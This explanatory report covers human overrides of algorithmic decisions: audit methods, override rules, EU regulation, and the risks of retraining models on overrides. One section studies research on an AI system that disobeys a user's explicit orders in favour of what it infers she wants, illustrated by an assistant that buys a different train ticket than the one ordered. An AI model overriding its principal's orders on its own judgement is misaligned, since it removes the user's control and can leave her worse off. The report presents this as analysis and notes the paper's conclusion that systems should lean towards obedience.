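Companies can randomise by shop instead of by decision, as in Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment at the car-parts retailer. This suits decisions that affect one another, such as which products share a shelf. Field experiments have also tested price overrides at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two experiments there to measure how the managers' interventions affected commercial performance.

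### Experiments that withhold the recommendation

An organisation can also hide the model's output from people in randomly chosen cases, as the Dane County trial did with its bail recommendations. This measures whether the advice improves people's decisions, but not whether their overrides improve on the model's output.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the method to compare the judge's accuracy with and without advice despite selective labels, but it works only if the recommendation affects the outcome through the decision alone. If a judge told a defendant that the tool had rated him dangerous, and this changed his behavior after release, the comparison would be invalid.

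People's response to a model can also change as they get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with this. It proposes a design in which some people always see the advice, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it at different times. These invented figures show how accurate each group might be in the third of five months.

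| Group | Months with advice | Accuracy in month 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never sees advice | None | 70% |
| Starts in month 3 | 3 to 5 | 78% |
| Always sees advice | 1 to 5 | 74% |
| Stops in month 3 | 1 and 2 | 66% |

The advice at first raises accuracy from 70% to 78% (the immediate effect). People who have had it since month 1 do four points worse than those who have just started, perhaps because they now accept bad advice or ignore good advice (the habituation effect), but the advice still helps by four points overall. People who lose it after two months do four points worse than those who never had it, which suggests that they have lost some skill (the skilling effect).

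A trial that shows or hides the advice case by case can't easily separate these effects, and it may also misestimate the overall effect. If each person sees advice on only half of their cases, they never get as used to it as they would if it were always there.

Suppose a tool is right in 90% of yes/no decisions, and constant exposure would eventually make people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. In Wang and Baiocchi's simplest model, agreement rises equally whether the tool is right or wrong, so accuracy rises by 16 points because the tool is usually right. A long trial that showed the advice in half of cases would produce only half of the increase in agreement, so it would understate the benefit by eight points. If people instead learned to ignore the tool, the trial would overstate the benefit.

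The Dane County trial randomised by case, and one judge heard all the cases. An earlier analysis of its data found no sign that seeing one recommendation affected later decisions, but it notes that the test might have been too weak to detect such an effect.

In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing agreement, their design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when exposure had a strong effect, and about 3,700 when it had a weak one. Few organisations have that many reviewers doing the same job. With fewer people, the landlord could randomly assign each staff member to always or never see the model's output. This would measure the overall effect at each point in the trial, but not how much of it came from habituation.

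### The EU rule for bank rating models

Article 172(3) of the EU Capital Requirements Regulation covers overrides at banks that rate borrowers with their own models and use the ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Each bank must set out when staff may override a rating and who may approve an override. It must document each override and the people responsible, then analyse how the overridden loans performed, including separately for each person. The regulation's 2024 amendments left these requirements unchanged.

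The rule covers overrides of the model's inputs as well as its outputs. If an analyst corrects a company's reported income and the rating improves, the correction counts as an override, even though nobody changed the rating directly.

Under the EBA's guidelines, banks should also record the size, reason and date of each override, and who made and approved it. They should limit overrides that lower the estimated risk, but not those that raise it. This protects against banks holding too little capital. But a bank that is too cautious can overcharge good customers or turn them away, so a useful audit scores overrides in both directions.

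Banks must also compare the model's predictive power before and after overrides, which is the same idea as forecast value added. The bank that questioned the EBA described one way to do this. Suppose the model gave a group of borrowers a 4% chance of default, and staff moved them to a grade with a 2% chance. If 3% defaulted, the staff were right to lower the estimate but lowered it too far, which the bank would call a distortion. But the staff's estimate would be no worse than the model's, and if 2.5% defaulted, it would be better.

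Banks are required to analyse each person's overrides, but one person may make too few to reveal their skill. If an analyst overrides 50 ratings and each borrower has a 2% chance of default, one default is expected. Whatever the analyst's skill, there is a 36% chance of seeing none and an 8% chance of seeing three or more. Banks need to shrink each analyst's score heavily towards the average, or collect several years of data, before judging anyone.

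### How audits mislead

The most common mistake is treating the override rate as a measure of quality. The landlord's staff overrode 4% of the model's outputs, which could mean the model is good or the staff rarely check it. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of views on mortgage lending, warns that frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between a scoring system and the lender's policies or aims.

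The EBA tells banks to set a maximum override rate for each model and to act if staff exceed it. The limit is reasonable as a warning, but if managers turn it into a target, staff can meet it by accepting outputs they know are wrong.

Some organisations count every accepted output as correct and every override as a model error. By that measure, the landlord's model is 96% accurate, but it is right about 93% of the time. About 480 errors that the staff missed are counted as correct, and 210 outputs that were right until someone changed them are counted as model errors.

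Overrides should be compared with the model's answers to the same cases. Comparing them with accepted outputs is misleading because people tend to override difficult cases. When the landlord's staff lowered a priority, they were right only 57% of the time, compared with 95% for the outputs they accepted. But the model would have been right in only 29% of the cases where they lowered the priority, so stopping these overrides would have reduced accuracy.

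An audit can miss overrides that happen outside the system. In the San Francisco Fed's collection, the researcher Dan Immergluck warns that lenders may leave discriminatory overrides to outside mortgage brokers, so that few or none appear in the lender's records. Staff may also change a model's inputs until it gives the answer they want. The log then shows that they accepted the output, which hides the override unless the log also records the original inputs.

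Immergluck cites a case in which a lender's overrides favoured non-minority applicants. Auditors can look for this by comparing applicants with similar scores and finances, both approved and denied. In the same collection, Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank recommends such comparisons and says his bank reviewed every mortgage it had denied to a minority applicant. That review can catch wrongful denials, but not overrides that helped other applicants with equally weak scores.

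Finally, managers may train the people with the worst scores and then credit the training when they improve. Reviewer C repaired errors in only 13% of the overrides that made a difference, but the best estimate of C's true rate was 34%. C will therefore probably do better in the next six months, even if the training has no effect. To find out whether the training works, the landlord would have to train a random half of its low scorers and compare them with the other half.

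## Deciding who may override, and how

The landlord's staff repaired 150 errors and introduced 210, so forbidding overrides would improve accuracy but lose all 150 repairs. The table compares some other rules, assuming that staff keep overriding as before and that a second person approves 80% of the overrides that repair an error and 40% of those that introduce one.

| Who may override | Second reviews needed | Errors repaired | Errors introduced | Net value |
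|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any staff member | 0 | 150 | 210 | −60 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff with new facts from the tenant | 0 | 75 | 35 | +40 |
| Staff, if a second person agrees | 400 | 120 | 84 | +36 |
| Staff with new facts, if a second person agrees | 120 | 60 | 14 | +46 |

Asking for new facts does slightly more good than a second review and takes much less work. Adding a second review to that rule raises the net value by only six and takes 120 extra reviews.

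Staff may change how they override, though. Some may start to describe their hunches as new facts, so somebody has to check at least a sample of the reasons they give. The Spanish banks' rules also allowed overrides only in exceptional cases, but loan officers made them routinely.

The landlord could also let only its best reviewers override. This requires enough data to identify them, and even the study of 62 bail judges couldn't reliably identify the skilled minority.

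### Capping the size of an override

When an output is a number, an organisation can limit how far people can change it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested such limits. In the first study, 288 people forecast how 20 real high school students had ranked in a maths test. They saw the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used, and they knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

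Most participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own before they started. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, 73% did. The groups that could change the forecasts made smaller errors on average because more of their members used the model.

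In a second study, with 816 people, the size of the cap hardly affected how many chose the model. When participants could not change its forecasts, 47% chose it, compared with 71% when they could move them by either 10 or five percentiles and 68% when they could move them by two. Those who chose the model didn't use their full allowance. With a cap of two percentiles, they moved its forecasts by 1.3 on average.

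In the third study, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, learned how large their errors were, and then chose a method for ten more.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Change the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Accept the model's forecasts | 18.2 |
| Change the model's forecasts freely | 20.3 |
| Use own forecasts | 24.5 |

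People chose their own methods, so the groups using each method may have differed in skill. But the researchers randomly assigned whether each person was offered capped or free changes, and those offered capped changes made smaller errors overall.

In the first round, when nobody could choose whether to use the model, people who had to accept its forecasts did at least as well as those allowed to make capped changes, but were less satisfied. A cap on changes therefore improves accuracy mainly where people would otherwise ignore the model. If an organisation can make everyone use the model, allowing capped changes may still prevent complaints and workarounds, but it probably won't make the forecasts more accurate.

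These participants knew nothing that the model didn't. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that a tight cap may not help when people have important private information. In Meehl's example, someone who knows the professor is in a hip cast could lower the 84% forecast only to 74% under a ten-point cap. The manufacturers' sales planners were also right more often with large changes than with small ones, so a cap would have blocked many of their best adjustments. Their employers would have done better to discourage small changes and ask for evidence for large ones.

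### Combining independent judgements

Instead of asking people to judge the model's answer, an organisation can ask them to judge the case without seeing it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe a simple way to combine the two for yes/no decisions:

1. One person and the AI decide the case independently.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

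A person always approves the final answer, but the AI's answer changes only if both people independently reach the opposite one. Let *p* be each person's accuracy and *m* the AI's. If everyone's errors are independent, the people repair an error when both are right and the AI is wrong, and introduce one when both are wrong and the AI is right. The tree's accuracy is therefore

*m* + *p*²(1 − *m*) − (1 − *p*)²*m*.

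This rearranges the formula from Berger and colleagues. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the tree improves accuracy only if each person is right more than 75% of the time. The table shows three invented cases, each with 1,000 decisions. In the second, the two people often make the same mistakes.

| Each person's accuracy | Both people wrong | Errors repaired | Errors introduced | Final accuracy |
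|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, independent errors | 4% of cases | 64 | 36 | 92.8% |
| 80%, shared errors | 10% of cases | 70 | 90 | 88.0% |
| 70%, independent errors | 9% of cases | 49 | 81 | 86.8% |

People's errors tend to overlap because they rely on similar information and reason about it in similar ways. Berger and colleagues simulated the tree with existing data on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets, but it beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points while using 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. The tree is therefore most useful where the law or the public requires a person to approve each decision, and less useful where the only aim is accuracy.

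The tree was also more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. *Beyond AI advice* compared the two in ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions and found gains in all ten, ranging from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an overall gain of 4.45 points. These comparisons were also simulations, made by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI.

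The difference comes from how people handle disagreement. When the AI was right and the first person initially disagreed, that person switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person chose it 71% of the time. But cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, that person kept the correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person chose it only 47% of the time.

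On the cases the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. But the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the tree was more accurate on average. It may still be the wrong choice if the main reason for human review is to catch rare but serious AI errors.

The tree also needs more staff. The first person must judge every case without help, and a second person had to settle between 22% and 49% of them. *Beyond AI advice* suggests saving the best people for the second role. Compared with giving the first person AI advice, using a highly accurate second person raised accuracy by 17 points when the first was among the weakest and by 5.6 points when the first was among the strongest. When the second person was among the weakest, the tree did slightly worse than AI advice.

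Most models produce a probability, so an organisation can adjust the tree to avoid the more serious kind of error by changing the cut-off for a "yes". If a hospital sets the cut-off so low that the AI flags every scan, the hospital clears a patient only when two people independently find nothing. If it sets the cut-off so high that the AI flags none, the hospital recalls a patient only when two people see a problem. Cut-offs in between give a compromise between the two. The arbitration in breast screening also brings in extra people when readers disagree, but the arbitrators could see what the AI had marked.

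### Sending each case to a person or the model

An organisation can also decide in advance which cases people will handle, an arrangement called routing. It should send a case to a person only if people do better than the model on cases of that type. Many systems instead send people whatever the model is unsure about, which doesn't always help.

Suppose the landlord's model is right on 95% of clear messages but only 75% of vague ones. If staff read the same vague messages and are right only 65% of the time, routing those messages to them adds ten errors per 100. If staff phone the tenant first and are then right 85% of the time, routing removes ten errors per 100. The benefit comes from the phone call, so the landlord should route the cases where a call is likely to reveal something the message left out.

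The car-parts buyers succeeded with new products, and the trade-credit lenders succeeded with firms that had little public data. These results suggest where to try routing, though neither study tested a routing rule directly.

Some systems learn from past cases how much weight to give the person and the model on each new case. This can make better use of both than a fixed rule, but it requires past data, which the confirmation tree does not. A learned rule may also fail when the model, the staff or the cases change. The landlord should still check a random sample of the cases left to the model, because otherwise nobody will notice when it starts getting them wrong.

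### Reasons to keep overrides that cost accuracy

An audit can measure only the failures that happened while it was collecting data. Suppose the landlord's overrides cause 60 extra errors every six months, at an average cost of £100 each, or £6,000 in total. Suppose there is also a 1% chance in any six months that a software fault will make the model rate gas leaks as routine, causing £1 million of harm. If staff who can override would prevent that harm 80% of the time, letting them override is worth £8,000, which is more than it costs. If they would prevent it only half the time, it is worth £5,000, which is less than it costs. Six months of ordinary repair requests can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

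People affected by a decision may also want to challenge it. A tenant who appeals against a "planned" rating needs someone with the authority to change it. The landlord can give that authority to a small appeals team without letting all staff override the model. Overrides made on appeal may also be more accurate than ordinary ones, because the tenant can supply facts that the model didn't have.

Legal responsibility is another reason to let people override an AI. *Beyond AI advice* points out that the law can hold a human expert accountable but not an algorithm. It would be unfair, though, to blame a doctor for a treatment she had no power to refuse. An employer that holds a person responsible for a decision should let that person refuse to carry it out.

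Finally, the model may have been trained for the wrong goal. Suppose the landlord trained its model to predict which problems would lead to complaints. The model would give low priority to tenants who rarely complain, however bad their leaks. If the audit also used complaints as its reference standard, it would count staff decisions to raise those priorities as errors. The audit can therefore rate overrides as harmful even though they correct priorities that the wrong goal produced.

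### When following every order gives worse results

If people's orders are often mistaken, a system might serve them better by working out what they want. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse this possibility mathematically. By "robot" they mean any autonomous system. Their argument starts from four premises:

1. The person and the system have the same goal, which is to get the person what she wants.
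2. The person knows what she wants, but the system does not.
3. The system can learn what she wants from her orders.
4. The person sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve her own goal.

For example, a woman uses an AI assistant to book trains. Her past bookings suggest that she will pay about £20 to save an hour. One evening she orders a ticket that costs £60 more than another and arrives half an hour earlier. An obedient assistant buys it, but one that goes by her past choices values the half hour at £10 and buys the cheaper ticket. If she had misread the prices, the cheaper ticket leaves her £50 better off.

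In the mathematical model, each action has features, such as price and travel time, and its value to the person is a weighted sum of them. The system isn't given the weights. The person orders each action with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*β*), where *Q* is the action's value to her, so she tends to order better actions but sometimes orders worse ones. If *β* is close to zero, she nearly always orders the best action. If *β* is very large, she orders almost at random.

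Milli and colleagues define the system's advantage as the average value of what it does minus the average value of what the person ordered. A system that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a system can improve on the orders only by sometimes disobeying. They prove that a system with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than an obedient one, because it can always obey and will do something else only if its evidence suggests that would be better. Always obeying is best only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the system can eventually gain, although it takes longer to learn from her orders.

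The proof requires the system's model to include everything the person cares about. Suppose the woman ordered the expensive ticket because she had hurt her knee and only that train had step-free access. The assistant considers only price and time, so the order looks like a mistake, and disobeying it leaves her with a ticket she can't use.

In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, a system missing some features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the system more obedient, and it eventually gained as much as a system with the correct features. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

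They also propose a test for missing features in a system that acts on whichever weights make the person's orders most likely. After a single order, such a system should nearly always agree with it, because some set of weights usually makes that order the best choice. The system obeys for a trial period and checks, for each order taken alone, whether any weights would lead it to do the same. If it often finds none, its model probably lacks something the person cares about, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, systems with missing features did better than without the test, and those with complete models did just as well.

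The simulated people make random mistakes, and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Real people can make the same mistake repeatedly, and a system might learn it as a preference. The first premise may also fail. If a company built the booking assistant to maximise its commission, learning more about the woman would not make it serve her better. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, systems should lean towards obedience.

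A model's own calculation is a poor reason to ignore a person's objection, because the calculation is least reliable when the model has left out something important. That is also when the person most needs to be able to object.

### Stopping a system without choosing its answer

An organisation can let people stop a model without letting them replace its answers as they like. Staff can stop the landlord's model during a software fault if they notice that something is badly wrong, but to replace a priority they must know the right one, and the audit showed that they often did not. The landlord can therefore let many people stop the model but only a few replace its answers.

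| Action | Who may take it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one decision | Any member of staff | A second person sets the priority within an hour, without seeing the model's answer |
| Enter a different priority | Staff with a new fact, if a second person agrees | The auditor later scores the change |
| Stop the whole model | Any member of staff | Staff set all priorities by hand until a manager and an engineer agree to restart it |

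This arrangement should still catch most of the errors caused by a fault like the one that affects gas leaks, while preventing many of the ordinary harmful overrides. It works only if the landlord has a safe way to manage without the model. Stopping the model does no good if all the requests then sit unread, and switching off a machine that is giving a patient a drug could be more dangerous than letting it run.

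Staff who can't lower a request's priority could instead hold it until the crew's schedule is full. The one-hour limit makes this harder, and the landlord should audit holds as it does overrides.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers both powers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that develop high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

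- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article also mentions overriding and reversing individual outputs, so a stop button alone is not enough. But it doesn't require that one person be free to choose the new answer alone, so a rule that a second person must agree seems compatible with it.

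For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the article also bars anyone from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either person can therefore block a match by declining to confirm it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

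Rules like this can give false assurance. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies then make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would rather make institutions the main safeguard than rely on individual reviewers. But Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

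The evidence on harmful overrides supports Green's first point, though not in every setting, since the critical care physicians and the Seoul doctors improved on the advice they received. Article 14 requires developers to make effective oversight possible, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The landlord could measure that share by running drills on a copy of the system. For example, it could make the copy rate gas leaks as routine. If only two of 20 staff stopped the copy, the stop button would offer much less protection than the landlord assumed.

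## When training a predictive model on overrides helps or harms it

The obvious next step for the landlord is to retrain the model on the 400 overrides in the log, which means fitting it again to data that includes recent cases. Each case has a label, the answer the model should learn to give. An override can supply that label, but the landlord can also use the override in other ways.

| Use of an override | What the landlord does | When it works |
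|---|---|---|
| As the correct label | Trains the model to give the answer that the staff member entered | The new answers are usually right |
| As a signal to seek the true answer | Asks a surveyor to judge the case and trains on the surveyor's answer | Staff override wrong outputs more often than right ones |
| As evidence about what the model lacks | Finds the fact behind the override and adds it to the model's inputs | Staff record their reasons |
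| As data for predicting when to defer | Trains the system to pass some cases to staff | The log shows how well staff do on each kind of case |

Only 150 of the landlord's 400 overrides were right, so they are poor labels. They are still a good guide to the model's errors, because the model was wrong far more often in the cases staff overrode than in those they accepted.

The next table counts the wrong labels in the 10,000 requests under different choices, assuming that the surveyors are always right.

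| Labels the landlord trains on | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Staff's final decisions | 730 (7.3%) |
| The model's original outputs | 670 (6.7%) |
| Overrides based on new facts from the tenant, and the model's outputs for everything else | 630 (6.3%) |
| Accepted outputs only, with the 400 overridden cases left out | 480 of 9,600 (5.0%) |
| Accepted outputs, plus surveyors' answers for the 400 overridden cases | 480 (4.8%) |

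If surveyors relabel the 400 overridden cases, they correct 250 wrong labels. Relabeling 400 random accepted cases would correct about 20. Leaving out the overridden cases gives nearly the same share of wrong labels as relabeling them and takes no effort, but the model then learns nothing from the cases that were hardest for it to predict.

### Random errors and shared errors

The quality of the retrained model depends on more than the number of wrong labels. A model learns from many similar cases, so its answer tends towards the most common label among them. If people's errors are independent, the errors partly cancel.

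Suppose staff override several similar requests, there are only two possible answers, and each override is right with probability *p*. The majority of five independent overrides is right with probability

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)².

| Each override is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 68% | 85% |
| 40% of the time | 32% | 15% |

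More data improves the labels if people are usually right and worsens them if people are usually wrong. Of the landlord's overrides that made a difference, those based on new facts were right 68% of the time, and those based on the staff member's experience only 19%. A model trained on the second kind would make the staff's mistakes more consistently than any one staff member does.

Errors that everyone shares don't cancel out in a majority vote. Suppose a training course taught all the staff the same false rule, which makes everyone wrong on 30% of cases. On the rest, each person is independently right 86% of the time. Each person is still right about 60% of the time overall, but the majority can be right at most 70% of the time, however many people vote.

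Experiments with photographs also suggest that people's errors are harder to remove than random ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses a trained model to flag labels as probably wrong, then retrains without them. On a task with 100 categories and labels randomly changed at a rate of 60%, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 86.9%. When the wrong labels came from human annotators, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 75.7%, although over 95% of the removed labels were wrong. One likely reason is that people tend to confuse the same pairs of similar objects.

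### A model of the judge

A model can be more accurate than the person whose judgements it learned from. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from personality-test scores whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted their ratings from 11 test scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

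For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist did. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. The gain was small, though, with an average correlation of .31 for the formulas and .28 for the psychologists.

Goldberg explains the result with an equation for a judge's accuracy:

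accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

*R*ₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis, and *R*ₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's ratings. *G* is the agreement between those two formulas, and *C* reflects any accurate insight that a linear formula misses. The model of the judge has an accuracy of *G* × *R*ₑ because it applies the judge's own weights without the inconsistency that fatigue and distraction cause.

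For the typical psychologist, *G* was .68 and *R*ₑ was .46, so the formula's correlation with the outcome was their product, .31. Multiplying that by the psychologist's *R*ₛ of .77 gives .24, and insights outside the formula added less than .05 to the psychologist's own correlation.

The formula removes only the psychologist's inconsistency. If the psychologist gives a test score too much weight, so does the formula. A simple formula from earlier research reached .44, well above the typical psychologist's model. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning that if judges have "common misconceptions" about the information, a model of them will use a poor strategy too.

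Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of .35, higher than that of the typical model of one psychologist. Fitting a formula to the average did not improve the correlation (.33), since averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. An organisation that can get several opinions on each case may therefore do better by averaging them than by training a model on one person's opinions.

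### Which cases get a human label

Goldberg's psychologists rated every patient, but overrides come only from cases that somebody chose to contest, and they always disagree with the model. A model trained only on overridden cases would learn to reverse its earlier answers, including the 210 that were right. If staff mostly contest priorities when a tenant phones, the model also gets few corrections for tenants who never phone.

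Adding the accepted outputs creates a different problem, because the log marks them all as correct, including the 480 errors that staff missed. The training data would then contain about three errors marked as correct for every error that staff corrected.

Training a model on its own predictions sometimes helps. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) cites several studies in which retraining on a mix of the original labels and the model's predictions improved accuracy, especially when many of the labels were wrong. The predictions can average out random mistakes in the labels. But the method needs labels that don't come from the model, and the accepted outputs in the landlord's log are the model's own predictions.

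### When a prediction changes the outcome

An organisation can avoid copying its staff's mistakes by training the model on later outcomes instead of their decisions. But decisions based on the model's predictions can change those outcomes.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe two ways retraining a predictive model can go wrong. One is a self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose a hospital offers a scarce form of life support only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and a model estimates a 9% chance for transplant patients with severe lung failure. Doctors withhold the treatment and the patients die. When engineers retrain the model on these deaths, it predicts a 0% chance of survival, so nobody finds out whether the treatment has become good enough to save such patients.

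Successful warnings can make a retrained model less accurate. If a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure and doctors prevent it, the record shows a high-risk patient who turned out fine. The prediction looks like a false alarm, and a model retrained on many such records will underestimate the danger.

### Simulations of the self-fulfilling loop

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated the self-fulfilling loop with about 31,000 intensive care records. The model predicted which patients would die. When it predicted that a patient who had survived would die, and the simulated doctor believed it, the researchers changed the record to a death, as if the patient had received only palliative care. Then they retrained the model and repeated the process.

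This simplified calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how the loop works. Of every 1,000 patients, 900 would survive, and the model wrongly flags 20% of them (180). If doctors follow every flag and all 180 die, the records contain 180 deaths caused by the model as well as the 100 that would have happened anyway. Engineers then reset the cut-off so that the model flags 20% of recorded survivors. The 180 no longer count as survivors, so the model now also flags 20% of the other 720 (144). In total, it wrongly flags 324 of the 900 patients who would have survived, which raises its true false-alarm rate from 20% to 36%.

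| Number of retrainings | False-alarm rate if doctors follow every wrong flag | False-alarm rate if doctors override half of them at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 36% | 28% |
| 2 | 49% | 31% |
| 3 | 59% | 32% |
| Eventually | 100% | 33% |

Overrides limit the damage because each one adds a correct label to the data. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, the false-alarm rate rose more slowly when doctors followed only some of the predictions.

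AUROC, a common accuracy measure, can miss this kind of damage. It is the chance that a model scores a patient who dies above one who survives, so it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and in the example the ranking never changes. In one of the simulations, AUROC stayed stable while the false-alarm rate kept rising.

Adam and colleagues also tested a model trained on the first two years of data and never updated. It did better than one retrained every year on the corrupted records, but much worse than one retrained on clean records.

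These simulations are a worst case because they assume that every patient whose doctor believes a wrong prediction of death then dies. They show how a loop could develop, but they don't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether software could find the corrupted labels. On credit-risk data, none of the three methods it compared did better than chance. Errors caused by the model are harder to detect than random errors because they fit the pattern the model has already learned, whereas random errors usually contradict the labels of similar cases.

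Some precautions slowed the damage. Simpler models and models with limits on how closely they could fit the data deteriorated less. Keeping old data helped, and frequent retraining on only the most recent cases was especially harmful. Leaving out every new case that the model had flagged worked best on the intensive care data, though it also discards many cases in which the patient did die.

Adam and colleagues also compared two ways of halving the number of corrupted labels. Correcting a random half of the model's wrong flags preserved accuracy better than using a stricter cut-off that produced half as many wrong flags. Random correction provides some correct labels for every kind of patient the model gets wrong, while a stricter cut-off helps only with borderline patients. Reviewers who catch only half the errors can therefore still protect the training data, provided they don't all miss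 the same kind of error or introduce many of their own.

### Simulations of successful treatment

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used data from 130,000 patients to simulate the opposite loop, in which doctors act on some of a model's correct warnings and prevent the predicted deaths. Even when doctors did this for only 5% of correct warnings, one retraining cut AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity (here, the share of survivors not flagged) from 44% to 27%. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell less, from 60% to 48%.

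Using one model can also damage the data used to train another. In a second simulation, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, which can lead to death. When half of its correct warnings prevented the injury, the data for training a new model to predict death lost 185 of its 1,074 deaths. Neither marking the patients doctors had treated because of a warning in the data nor leaving those patients out fully solved the problem.

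Successful treatment can also make engineers retrain a model that has nothing wrong with it. Suppose a model warns about 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment, and treatment prevents 30 of those cases. The records will show that 20% of the warnings were right, when the true figure is 50%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, correct for this by adding the prevented cases back:

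true share = observed share + prevented cases ÷ warnings = 20% + 30%.

In the simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. But the correction requires an estimate of how many cases the treatment prevented. That estimate depends on the assumption that the records include everything that affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates, which nobody can fully test.

A doctor who overrides a warning may leave the patient untreated, and the outcome then shows whether the warning was right. However, doctors are more likely to override warnings about patients who look well, so these patients' outcomes may be a poor guide to other patients, which is an example of the selective labels problem.

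### Does retraining always make a model worse?

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that a model can recover from its own influence. He assumes that an outcome has two parts, one that the model doesn't affect and one that it does. For example, how long people watch a video depends on its quality and on how prominently a website displays it, which depends on the predicted watch time. If *f*\* is the quality and *f*ₜ is the current prediction, the next prediction is

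*f*ₜ₊₁ = (*αf*\* + *βf*ₜ) / (1 + *δ*).

Here *α* is the strength of the stable part, *β* is the strength of the model's influence, and *δ* is a penalty that engineers choose to keep predictions small. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the final prediction by *β*/(1 + *δ*). If *α* is 1, *β* is 0.5 and there is no penalty, the distance halves each time and the predictions settle at twice the quality, which preserves the ranking but not the scale. If *β* is 2, the predictions grow without limit unless *δ* is more than 1.

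This result depends on the model influencing all cases equally. If it influences some more than others, as with the transplant patients, the final predictions can put cases in the wrong order. The basic result also assumes that the influence is proportional to the prediction, whereas in Adam and colleagues' simulations a prediction matters only if it crosses a cut-off. Even a stable signal can be wrong, because retraining will preserve any mistaken belief that staff share independently of the model.

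A model's predictions can also get worse if it is never retrained. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* tested models that predict which children a hospital will admit. Between 2019 and 2024, the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799 for a model that was never retrained, and from 0.851 to 0.838 for one retrained every week. Monthly retraining worked about as well.

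### Getting better labels

The most direct remedy is to have independent reviewers relabel a sample that includes both overridden and accepted cases. If the landlord trains on the 700 cases the surveyors checked, it must weight them as in the audit, or difficult requests will be far too common in the data.

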